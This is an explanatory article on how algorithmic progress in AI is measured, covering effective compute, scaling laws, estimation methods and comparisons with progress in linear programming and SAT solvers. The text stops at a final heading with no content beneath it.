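# Measuring algorithmic progress and effective-compute gains in AI

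## What does it mean for a better algorithm to save compute?

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the decline over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Models improve partly because developers spend more computation on training them, and partly because better methods and data get more out of each operation. Computation is fairly easy to count, but improvements in methods are harder to measure because papers report results in units that can't be compared, and because equal gains on the same scale can differ greatly in difficulty. For example, raising accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is far more impressive than raising it from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five percentage points. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) borrowed an approach from classical computer science, which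 compares sorting methods by how many operations they need to sort the same list. It held performance fixed and measured the computation needed to reach it. Most later estimates use some form of this approach.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in floating point operations, or FLOP. It is a count and not a speed (the speed of a chip is in FLOP per second). For the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, a simple approximation gives the count:

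C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes during training, with repeated text counted each time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the six is the number of operations per token for each parameter, about two while the network makes its prediction and about four while the training procedure works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change. For models that send each token through only part of the network, N must be the number of parameters that a token uses.

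The European Commission's guidelines for AI developers give a real example of this calculation. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Where N and D are unknown, analysts can estimate compute from chip time instead. The guidelines put 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly 5 × 10^14 operations per chip per second. European law presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The largest known training run in the records of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

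### Pretraining, post-training and loss

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. In post-training, developers make the model useful by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding it for answers that people prefer and, in mathematics and programming, for answers that a program verifies as correct. Post-training used to take a small share of the compute, but it no longer does. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guesses that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 took about as much chip time in reinforcement learning, the reward-driven part of post-training, as GPT-4 took in pretraining. The formula 6ND covers only pretraining, so a full count has to add post-training compute.

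The usual yardstick in pretraining is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text that it has not seen. For a text of n tokens it is

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log P(token | the tokens before it)

where P is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.3 and a perplexity of 10, which is the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both. Perplexities compare directly only between models that cut text into tokens in the same way.

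Developers reduce loss to get models that can do more. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes performance, a hard metric such as loss, from capabilities, the problems a model can solve in the real world. Performance improves smoothly with compute, while capabilities may appear abruptly and are harder to predict. Post-training can also make a model much better at programming without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. Rates of progress in loss and in test scores are therefore different quantities, even when both are expressed as "times per year".

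### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to the resources that went into training. The best-known one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced DeepMind's model Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because human text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite data. The fitted values are E ≈ 1.69, A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28.

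Since C ≈ 6ND, a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade a larger model (N) against more training tokens (D). *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports experiments on models from 70 million to over 10 billion parameters, with four training lengths for each size, and identifies the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute. The line through these runs is the curve of performance against compute that the rest of the subject builds on. To stay on this curve, a developer has to increase N and D at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

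### The compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

A better method moves the curve to the left, so the same loss takes less compute. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which compute would have to grow under the old method to match the new method's results. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes how to find it.

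1. Train a model with compute C by the old method and record its performance.
2. Train a model with the same compute C by the new method and record its (better) performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach the better performance.
4. Divide: the gain is C′/C.

The gain from a better algorithm is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss, so an innovation that halves the compute has a gain of 2. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write the gain as a function f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. The gain can therefore change with the amount of compute, as it does when the two methods' curves of loss against compute are not parallel.

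Chinchilla is a convenient example because its innovation was only a better split between parameters and data. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP. The fitted formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher. It predicts the same loss for a model with the same network design but 20 tokens per parameter, which would have 35 billion parameters and 0.7 trillion training tokens. Training that model would take about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so the gain is about 3.4.

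Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain. If a new method has a gain of 4 over an older one, a run of 10^25 FLOP with the new method counts as 4 × 10^25 FLOP with the older one. If the developer also triples training compute to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, effective compute rises to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The concept is useful mainly because it puts increases in compute and improvements in methods on a single scale.

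A compute saving is only meaningful relative to a specific older method. Hernandez and Brown used the models of 2012 as their baseline and imagined scaling them up with more compute, parameters and data, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They also considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge budget, but dropped the idea because nobody can observe it.

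The gain also depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model post-trained on human instructions and preferences, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions, but it had no gain on many standard language tests. A gain of 5 on one benchmark is therefore a weaker improvement than five times the compute, which tends to help across tasks.

### Halving times and annual factors

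Researchers often express the speed of progress as a halving time, the time in which the compute needed for a fixed performance falls by half. For a developer with a constant budget, effective compute doubles in the same time. If the halving time is T months, the requirement after t months is 2^(−t/T) of what it was, so the saving over one year is a factor of

2^(12/T)

| Halving time | Saving in one year | Saving in five years |
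|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7x | 13x |
| 8 months | 2.8x | 180x |
| 6 months | 4x | 1,000x |
| 3.6 months | 10x | 100,000x |

An annual factor of g converts back to a halving time of T = 12/log₂(g) months. For example, 3x per year is a halving time of 7.6 months.

Several of these rows correspond to published figures. Sixteen months is Hernandez and Brown's result for image classifiers between 2012 and 2019. Eight months is the rounded figure for language models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Ten times per year is a recent best guess in an Epoch AI newsletter for all of training, including post-training. Because T is in an exponent, modest differences in months become large differences in annual factors. Ho and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for their preferred model, which converts to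 6.3x to 1.8x per year.

### Less compute, or a better result

If higher means better, a curve that moves to the left also lies higher at every point. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this shift. The access effect is that a given performance takes less investment over time, and the performance effect is that a given investment buys better performance over time. A small company sees mostly the access effect, because it can now train models that only large developers could train before. The large developers keep or raise their budgets and get results that nobody has achieved before.

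Pilz and colleagues measure investment in dollars, so the effects they describe reflect both better algorithms and cheaper hardware. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, partly because computation became cheaper. Measuring compute in FLOP instead of dollars excludes changes in hardware prices.

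The two readings are not always equivalent. In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a larger one and can reach nearly the same level with far less compute, which looks like a leftward shift. But Epoch AI points out that a developer whose largest model took 10^25 FLOP cannot use distillation to reach a higher level with another 10^25 FLOP, because there is no better model to learn from.

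The rate of algorithmic progress determines how long a model that only the richest developers can train today stays out of reach of smaller companies, universities and criminals. It also matters for forecasts, because a capability that is too expensive to build with present methods may become affordable within a few years if algorithmic efficiency improves 10x per year, but take much longer at 1.7x per year.

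### What the definition leaves out

The compute-equivalent gain does not include the compute needed to run a model. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) uses the standard approximation that training a model with N parameters takes about 6N FLOP per token and running it takes about 2N, so a smaller model needs less compute each time it is used. Developers deliberately give up training efficiency to get a smaller model. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, almost a hundred times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters. The Chinchilla formula predicts nearly the same loss for this model as for Chinchilla (1.95 against 1.94), with about a fifth more training compute. By the definition above, this is slightly less efficient than Chinchilla's training, though the model needs only about a ninth as much compute to produce each token.

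The error can also be in the opposite direction. One technique has a model write a hundred solutions to a mathematics problem and a second model choose the best. Davidson and colleagues estimate its gain at more than 26-fold on one benchmark, but each answer takes about 200 times as much compute. For this reason, they list the compute needed to run the models in a separate column.

The definition also leaves out the compute used before a run succeeds. Large training runs can fail through sudden jumps in the loss, and some innovations matter mainly because they prevent this. When researchers scaled up BERT, an early transformer model, the original layout worked at 336 million parameters, and a rearranged one kept training stable at 752 million. An innovation that makes more settings train reliably avoids many failed attempts, but a count of the final run misses that saving. Hernandez and Brown,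 who counted only the final run, list this among the limitations of their method. Such a count can also overstate the gain from an automated search for better network designs, because the search may use a lot of compute even if the final run uses little. Hernandez and Brown also left out gains from less precise number formats and from keeping chips busier, which save time and money without reducing the number of operations.

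The most serious omission is skills that the old method could not reach with any amount of compute. If the old curve flattens out below the new result, no C′ exists and the ratio C′/C is undefined. If the old method could match the new result only with an absurd amount of compute, the ratio exists but has little practical meaning. Hernandez and Brown give the example of DQN, a method that learned simple video games in 2013. Scaling it up to play the board game Go as well as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that matched the best human players, could easily have taken a thousand times more compute than AlphaGo used, or far more than that. Their own series for image classifiers begins with AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and does not count AlexNet being the first to reach its level as progress. They concluded that their approach probably understates algorithmic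 progress, and recommended looking at the whole curve where a single ratio becomes extremely large.

### "Algorithmic" or "software" progress

The word "algorithmic" is somewhat misleading. A model that reaches the same loss with fewer tokens may have a better learning method or better training text, and most estimates cannot separate the two. Ho and colleagues state that their measured savings include both. In this literature, "algorithmic progress" therefore usually includes better data. Epoch AI's newsletter instead uses the term "software progress" for that reason, which covers both algorithms and data.

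Some kinds of data do not fit well under either name. Redwood Research counts better code for filtering web pages as ordinary algorithmic research, but puts bought data and practice tasks that large numbers of paid workers build by hand in a different category. Such data does not act as a multiplier on training compute, a company can keep accumulating it by spending more, and it cannot be reduced to a few ideas that a competitor could copy.

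## How is a rate of algorithmic progress estimated?

A rate of progress compares the methods of different years, rather than just two methods as a compute-equivalent gain does. Researchers have only scattered results from models that differ in release date, training compute and test score all at once, not a full curve of performance against compute for each year's methods. The five main approaches to estimating a rate use such results or new experiments, and differ mostly in how they separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute.

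### A fixed threshold

The simplest approach is to choose a level of performance, find the least compute that had reached it by each date, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that compute. Suppose the least compute needed to reach a certain score in four successive years was 16, 8, 2 and 1 × 10^21 FLOP. The base-2 logarithms of 16, 8, 2 and 1 are 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the best-fitting line through them falls by 1.4 per year. Compute requirements therefore halve 1.4 times per year, which is a halving time of 8.6 months, or a 2.6-fold reduction each year.

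Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet's accuracy as their threshold. They retrained later networks from public code and recorded how many passes through the training set each one needed to match AlexNet. To get the training compute, they multiplied the number of passes by the number of images in the set and the operations per image. Only networks that set a new low in compute counted towards the trend.

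This approach needs no formula for how performance depends on compute, but its result is sensitive to details of training. Hernandez and Brown's original settings cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) tenfold after 30 passes, and many networks reached AlexNet's level in exactly the 31st. A smoother schedule often raised the measured efficiency by two to four times, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy. The result also depends on how long the baseline was trained. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the total measured gain would have been 30x instead of 44x.

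The choice of threshold can matter even more. Early models need only modestly more compute to reach an easy threshold, so better algorithms seem to save little. To reach a hard one, they might need an almost arbitrarily large amount, which makes the savings seem much larger. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated that the halving time for the compute image classifiers need ranged from 7.7 months at 60% accuracy to 0.7 months at 88%.

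The result also depends on which developers' models are in the data. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for the smallest training runs that scored 15%, corrected for guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Among major developers, the compute required fell from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP between early 2023 and early 2025, a factor of 50. With small developers included, it fell by a factor of nearly 8,000.

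Rates estimated from models released close together can be absurd. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and that GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold monthly reduction over a year would imply progress of 5^12, or more than 200 million times.

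A fixed threshold measures catch-up progress, which is the fall in compute needed to repeat what a model has already done. It doesn't directly measure how much algorithmic improvements contribute to capabilities that no model had before.

### An augmented scaling law

Using a threshold leaves out most of the data, because only models close to the chosen score count. Erdil and Besiroglu developed a method for image classifiers that uses every model, and Ho and colleagues adapted it to language models. Their version starts from the Chinchilla scaling law, which predicts the loss L from the number of parameters N and the amount of training data D.

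The central assumption is that better algorithms have the same effect as more parameters and more data. A model published in year Y has "effective parameters" and "effective data" that exceed its real ones by factors that grow exponentially from a reference year Y₀:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y₀))

Here g_N and g_D are yearly growth rates. Putting the effective quantities into the scaling law gives

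L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−α_year × (Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−β_year × (Y − Y₀))

where α_year = α × g_N and β_year = β × g_D. The analyst knows L, N, D and Y for each model, and a computer searches for the constants that best reproduce the recorded losses. The growth rate of effective parameters is then α_year/α. They double when e^(g_N × T) = 2, and the same reasoning applies to data, so the doubling times in years are

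T_N = (α/α_year) × ln 2

T_D = (β/β_year) × ln 2

Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute is about 6 × N_eff × D_eff, and its growth rate is the sum g_N + g_D. Since a doubling time is ln 2 divided by a growth rate, the doubling time of effective compute is

T_C = 1/(1/T_N + 1/T_D)

For example, suppose effective parameters double every 12 months and effective data every 24 months. Over two years, effective parameters grow fourfold and effective data twofold, so effective compute grows eightfold. That is three doublings in 24 months, or one every 8 months.

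The estimate for effective compute can be more reliable than the separate estimates it combines. In Ho and colleagues' fits, neither α_year nor β_year is statistically significantly different from zero, because fits with a high value for one have a low value for the other. The data can't show whether algorithms mostly saved parameters or data, but the combined estimate is still statistically significant.

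Analysts have to make choices about the formula, such as which constants may differ between tests and whether the exponents may change over time. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each model in the data, this procedure fits the formula to all the other models, predicts the omitted model's loss and records the squared error. It then averages the errors. The version they chose had an average error of 0.0486, while versions with no algorithmic progress had errors of 0.063 or more, so the publication date helps to predict the loss. But a version in which the scaling exponents also changed over time did equally well. Cross-validation can't decide between formulas that predict equally well but attribute the progress to different causes.

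Ho and colleagues estimated the confidence interval by bootstrapping. They drew a new data set of the same size at random from the original one, so that some models appeared several times and others not at all. They refitted the formula, calculated T_C and repeated the process 100 times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results. Models from the same paper tend to resemble each other, which can make such an interval too narrow, so they kept at most three models per paper.

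A bootstrapped interval reflects how much the estimate could vary with the sample of models, but not the chance that the formula is wrong. When Ho and colleagues pooled estimates from their ten best versions of the formula, the interval widened from 4.5–14.3 months to 1.5–17.6 months.

Small data sets need stronger assumptions. Erdil and Besiroglu found that about 5% of their bootstrap samples gave unrealistic values for the effect of data. They added priors, which pull each parameter towards zero unless there is strong evidence for a larger value. They also assumed a constant yearly rate because they had too few models, especially from the early years, to estimate each year separately. They warn that their result is not evidence that the true rate was constant.

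### When compute and algorithms rise together

Training compute has grown exponentially while algorithms have improved, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Suppose that a model's capability score S depends on the logarithm of its training compute and on its release date t in years:

S = k × ln C + b × t

If every developer follows the same trend in compute, ln C = g × t, then S = (k × g + b) × t. The data show the sum k × g + b, but many combinations of k and b have the same sum. For example, suppose that scores rise by 0.5 per year and compute grows by 4.5x per year, so that g = 1.5. All the rows in this table fit the data perfectly:

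| Effect of compute (k) | Yearly effect of algorithms (b) | Implied compute saving per year, e^(b/k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 33x |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 2.7x |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 1.2x |

Real models don't follow the trend exactly, and the exceptions make an estimate possible. A small recent model that matches a large old one is evidence of better algorithms. But such exceptions are few and may be unusual in other ways. Developers distilled some small recent models from larger ones, so the compute of the final training run leaves out part of what went into them. A developer with a very large budget may also have very good researchers, and an analysis can then attribute the effect of their skill to compute.

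More models of the same kind wouldn't remove this problem. One solution is to estimate k from models that share the same algorithms, such as a family that one developer trained at several sizes with the same recipe. Another is to run an experiment.

### A capability index

Most tests are useful for only a year or two, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them correctly. An index combines many tests into one longer series. Ho, Denain and colleagues give each model a capability and each test a difficulty and a slope, and assume that

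score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. On a test with difficulty 1 and slope 2, a model with capability 1 scores 50%, a model with capability 2 scores 88%, and a model with capability 3 scores 98%. The test hardly distinguishes between models above that level, but a harder test can.

The researchers find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once, in this case 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests. Two models with no test in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their tests. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set the difficulty of one test to 0 and its slope to 1. They build the index without information about dates or compute, so they can then study how it depends on both.

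In the next step they write

capability = k × ln C + b

where b measures the quality of a model's algorithms and data. They estimate k within three families of Meta's Llama models, in each of which the recipe stayed the same while compute varied. With k known, they calculate b for every model and measure how fast it rises among the most capable ones. The average k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 per year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, per year.

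The estimated rate depends heavily on k. The slope from Llama 2 gives about 4x per year, and the slope from Llama 3.1 gives about 20x. As a check, Ho, Denain and colleagues also estimated k from all models at once, which gave a higher k and only 2.7x per year for the most capable models. This is expected because later models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so a line fitted to all of them attributes some of the algorithms' effect to compute. An ordinary regression of capability on compute and release date gave about 20x per year. These methods differ mainly in how they divide the same rise in capability between compute and algorithms.

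The index also assumes that a single number can describe a model's abilities. This assumption holds fairly well for most tests, but Anthropic's Claude models do better on a programming test than their index scores predict, and worse on one that involves images.

Mertens and colleagues regressed scores on compute and time more directly, using only MMLU-Pro but many more models (809). They converted each score y to log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)), and fitted

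log-odds = constant + compute effect + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The developer effect corrects for changes in which developers release models. If efficient developers release a larger share of the models in later years, the average model improves even when no developer does, and a regression without developer effects would count this as progress over time. With this correction, the period effect measures only progress that developers share, so it leaves out lasting advantages that one company keeps to itself.

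In their data, ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. Models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) performed as if they had 7.5 times as much compute as models from the first (October 2022 to September 2023). At constant compute, that raises the log-odds by 0.79 × log₁₀(7.5), or about 0.69, enough to lift a score from 50% to 67%.

### A residual

Analysts can also estimate algorithmic progress without a separate figure for each model's algorithms. They measure how fast capabilities have grown, work out how much growth in effective compute this would require, and subtract the growth in actual compute. Economists estimate productivity growth in much the same way, by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital from growth in output.

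Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied this idea to the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. An agent's time horizon is the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that it completes half the time. They assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute A × C, where A is the multiplier from better algorithms. It follows that

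growth of horizon = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

where growth means the yearly change in the natural logarithm. The elasticity ε is the percentage by which the horizon grows when compute grows by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Solving for algorithms gives

growth of A = (growth of horizon)/ε − growth of C

A horizon that doubles every seven months has a logarithmic growth rate of 1.19 per year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.454, so the logarithmic growth rate of effective compute must have been 1.19/0.454 = 2.62 per year. If actual compute grew fourfold per year, it accounts for ln 4 = 1.39 of that. The remaining 1.23 came from algorithms, which therefore contributed e^1.23 = 3.4x per year. Their own data give about 3.5x.

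Small errors in ε have a large effect on the result of the subtraction. In the same example, ε = 0.4 gives 4.9x per year and ε = 0.5 gives 2.7x. The capability index method is also sensitive to errors in k, because dividing the rise in b by k is equivalent to dividing the total rise in capability by k and then subtracting the growth in compute.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated ε from only two families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and advise caution about applying it to other models. They inferred the Qwen models' horizons from scores on other tests. Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had less data per parameter. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could reach the same loss according to the Chinchilla formula. This brought the relationship between compute and horizon closer to a straight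 line, though the largest models may still gain somewhat less from extra compute.

The residual has the advantage of including gains from post-training, which a scaling law for text prediction leaves out. But it also includes every other unexplained gain, so the estimate of algorithmic progress will be too high if agents do better because they use more compute while working on a task, or if analysts underestimate the growth of training compute.

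### A controlled experiment

Experimenters can avoid the problem of compute and algorithms rising together by setting the amount of compute themselves. They train an old and a new method on the same data and measure the compute-equivalent gain directly. If the gain is 4x and the methods appeared three years apart, this gain alone amounts to 4^(1/3), or about 1.6x, per year.

Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments on small language models. Many were ablations, which remove or reverse one component of a modern model to measure how much compute it was saving. Gains from separate ablations don't necessarily multiply, because the savings from different components can overlap. In these experiments, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7x, but a model with all the changes gained only 7.9x. Estimating the total gain therefore requires comparing the complete old method directly with the complete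 new one.

To test whether a gain changes with compute, the researchers used each method to train models of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and tuned the learning rate for each method across the sizes. They subtracted the loss that would remain with unlimited resources and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute. The power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the horizontal distance between two methods' lines gives the gain.

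Gundlach and colleagues then turned the gains into a rate by matching each year to the typical compute of notable models, which has grown by about 4.1x per year, and reading off the gain at that level. This required extending the lines from very small models to about 10^22 FLOP, the level they used for 2023. Extrapolating that far turns small errors in the slopes into large errors in the estimated gain. The rate also depends on how fast developers increased their compute, because some gains grow with scale.

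An experiment can identify the effect of a particular change much better than a survey of published models can. However, a fair comparison needs good settings for both methods, and researchers know far more about tuning current ones. If the older method is badly tuned, the experiment overstates the newer one's advantage. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with SGD, an older rule for adjusting parameters, when training processed more than 128 examples at a time. Other researchers have found that, with the right settings, SGD comes close to Adam, the rule that largely replaced it.

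Better training data is also hard to test in this way, because the loss depends on how closely the training text resembles the test text. Gundlach and colleagues used published estimates for data instead of running their own experiments. Outsiders can't test techniques that companies keep secret, and few researchers can afford to repeat old methods at the scale of today's largest models.

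## How fast did algorithms improve in classical computing problems and chess?

Researchers have measured algorithmic progress in older kinds of software for much longer than in neural networks. Classical problems are easier to study because the task stays the same for decades, an answer is either right or wrong, and old programs often still run on new machines. These studies measure savings in the computation needed to solve a problem, not to train a model, but they still give a sense of what rates of progress are normal for algorithms and how much a measured rate depends on the choice of test problems.

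### Linear programming

Linear programming finds the quantities that minimise a cost or maximise a profit within a set of limits, where the cost or profit and the limits are all linear functions of those quantities. Factories and transport companies use it to plan their operations. If some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to send, the problem is a mixed-integer program and is usually much harder to solve. Companies have sold software called solvers for both kinds of problem since the 1980s.

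Ho and colleagues report that Robert Bixby, the original developer of the solver CPLEX, compared its versions and found speed-ups of over 1,000x between 1988 and 1995. That is a doubling about every eight months, which happens to match Ho and colleagues' own estimate for language models. Progress then slowed. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) describes a later comparison of versions from 1997 to 2001, in which the average speed-up on 677 problems was 2.3x, although very large problems gained more than 20x.

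In their own tests, Koch and colleagues compared the best result from several solvers of about 2001 with the best from several of about 2020, running them all with default settings on the same modern computer. On problems that both generations could solve within 24 hours, the new solvers were about 9 times faster for linear programs and 50 times faster for mixed-integer ones. They also ran the same old code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on the modern computer, and found that hardware had become about 20 times faster. The new solvers could use eight processor cores and most of the old ones used only one, so some of the gain attributed to algorithms comes from parallel work, which saves time but doesn't reduce the number of operations.

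| Solvers and type of problem | Period | Speed-up from algorithms | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPLEX, linear | 1988–1995 | over 1,000x | 8 months |
| CPLEX, linear | 1997–2001 | 2.3x | 40 months |
| Best of several, linear | about 2001–2020 | 9x | 76 months |
| Best of several, mixed-integer | about 2001–2020 | 50x | 43 months |
| Mixed-integer solvers in general | 1991–2015 | 780,000x | 15 months |

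The 780,000x figure comes from *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), and Hernandez and Brown give a similar rate for mixed-integer solvers, a doubling every 13 months over 21 years. These figures are far above the 50x that Koch and colleagues found, partly because they include the 1990s. According to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), one version of CPLEX was almost ten times faster than the previous one, mainly because its developers had added cutting planes, which are extra constraints that rule out fractional solutions but no whole-number ones. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that switched off one kind of cutting plane at a time. Much of the theory was decades old, and the most useful kind was the oldest, from 1960. Some of the fast progress of the 1990s was therefore a one-time gain from putting existing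 ideas into practice.

The measured speed-up also depends heavily on how unsolved problems are counted. Of 240 mixed-integer problems in a standard collection, the old solvers could not finish 149 within a day, even on the modern computer. The new solvers finished these in an average of 104 seconds. The true speed-up on these problems is unknown because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have needed. When Koch and colleagues counted each failure as taking exactly the time limit, the overall speed-up was 37x with a one-hour limit and 335x with a 24-hour limit. Counting each failure as a hundred times the 24-hour limit gave 8,125x. They therefore reported the 50x speed-up and the number of newly solvable problems separately. The compute-equivalent gain in AI has the same weakness when an old method can't reach the new result.

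### SAT solving

Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of finding true-or-false values for variables that make a logical formula true, or proving that none exist. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared the effects of hardware and algorithms by running three solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a computer from 1999, and three solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a computer from 2019. The table shows how many of 200 problems each group solved, counting a problem as solved if at least one solver finished it within 15 minutes.

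| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 87 | 124 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 124 | 198 |

New hardware alone and new algorithms alone each added 37 problems, but together they added 111. On the old computer, the average new solver solved 94 problems, slightly more than the 80 that the average old solver solved on the new one. These results depend on the test set, since Fichte and colleagues excluded problems that were far beyond the old solvers or too large for the old computer. One of the new solvers, which had won a major competition in 2019, solved only 77 problems on the old machine. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware, so even this experiment can't fully separate the two sources of progress.

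They also tested programs by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had implemented solving methods from different periods in a uniform style. On the 2019 computer, his version of the method dominant in the early 1990s solved 4 problems, while his version of its successor solved 98. The successor's main new idea was that when a set of choices leads to a contradiction, the solver records a rule that prevents it from trying that combination again.

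Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, calculated the annual rate of improvement in the SAT competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011, using industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive contests. The best solving time fell by an average of 19% per year. It fell by 9% per year for problems that had initially taken less than a second, and by 24% for those that had taken more than 100 seconds.

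### A survey of 113 problems

Solvers may be unusually successful examples. In 2010, a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors in many areas. Sherry and Thompson point out in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* that the council relied on a single production-planning problem. The problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Algorithms made solving it about 43,000 times faster, and hardware about 1,000 times faster. Grace thinks the example was very likely chosen because its speed-up was so large.

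Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, looked for a more representative sample. From 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers, they identified 113 "algorithm families", each containing all the algorithms for one problem. They included only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer. They counted an algorithm as an improvement if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with input size than that of earlier algorithms.

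Because of this growth rate, the gain from a better algorithm depends on the size of the input. A simple way to sort a list of n items takes about n² steps, while a better one takes about n × log₂ n. For 1,000 items, that is 1,000,000 steps against about 10,000, a gain of 100x. For a million items, it is 10^12 steps against about 20 million, so the same change of algorithm gives a gain of 50,000x.

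| Input size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Individual families often differed widely from the median. Just under half improved little or not at all, even for large inputs. At the other extreme, 14% improved by more than 1,000% per year, typically because a new algorithm's step count grew as a fixed power of the input size n instead of exponentially. Progress also came in rare, large jumps, while hardware improved fairly smoothly. One example is the problem of finding the run of consecutive entries with the largest sum in a list of n numbers. The first algorithm, from 1977, took about n³ steps. Researchers reduced this to n², then to n log n, and by 1982 to n. The growth rate can't fall any further because a correct algorithm has to read all n numbers.

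Counting steps in this way ignores constant factors, so an algorithm that takes 100n steps counts the same as one that takes n. Sherry and Thompson checked this for the 65% of families where they could reconstruct the actual number of steps, and found nearly the same improvements. The focus on worst cases is a more serious limitation. Every known algorithm for SAT takes exponential time in the worst case, and Sherry and Thompson count a change from one exponential algorithm to another as no effective improvement. Their measure would therefore miss the progress that SAT solvers have made on practical problems.

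Theoretical guarantees can also overstate practical progress. In 1979, the ellipsoid method became the first algorithm for linear programs whose running time was guaranteed not to grow exponentially with problem size, a major theoretical advance. But as far as Huang and colleagues know, no widely used solver has ever included it, because it is slow and numerically unstable in practice.

### Where progress ends

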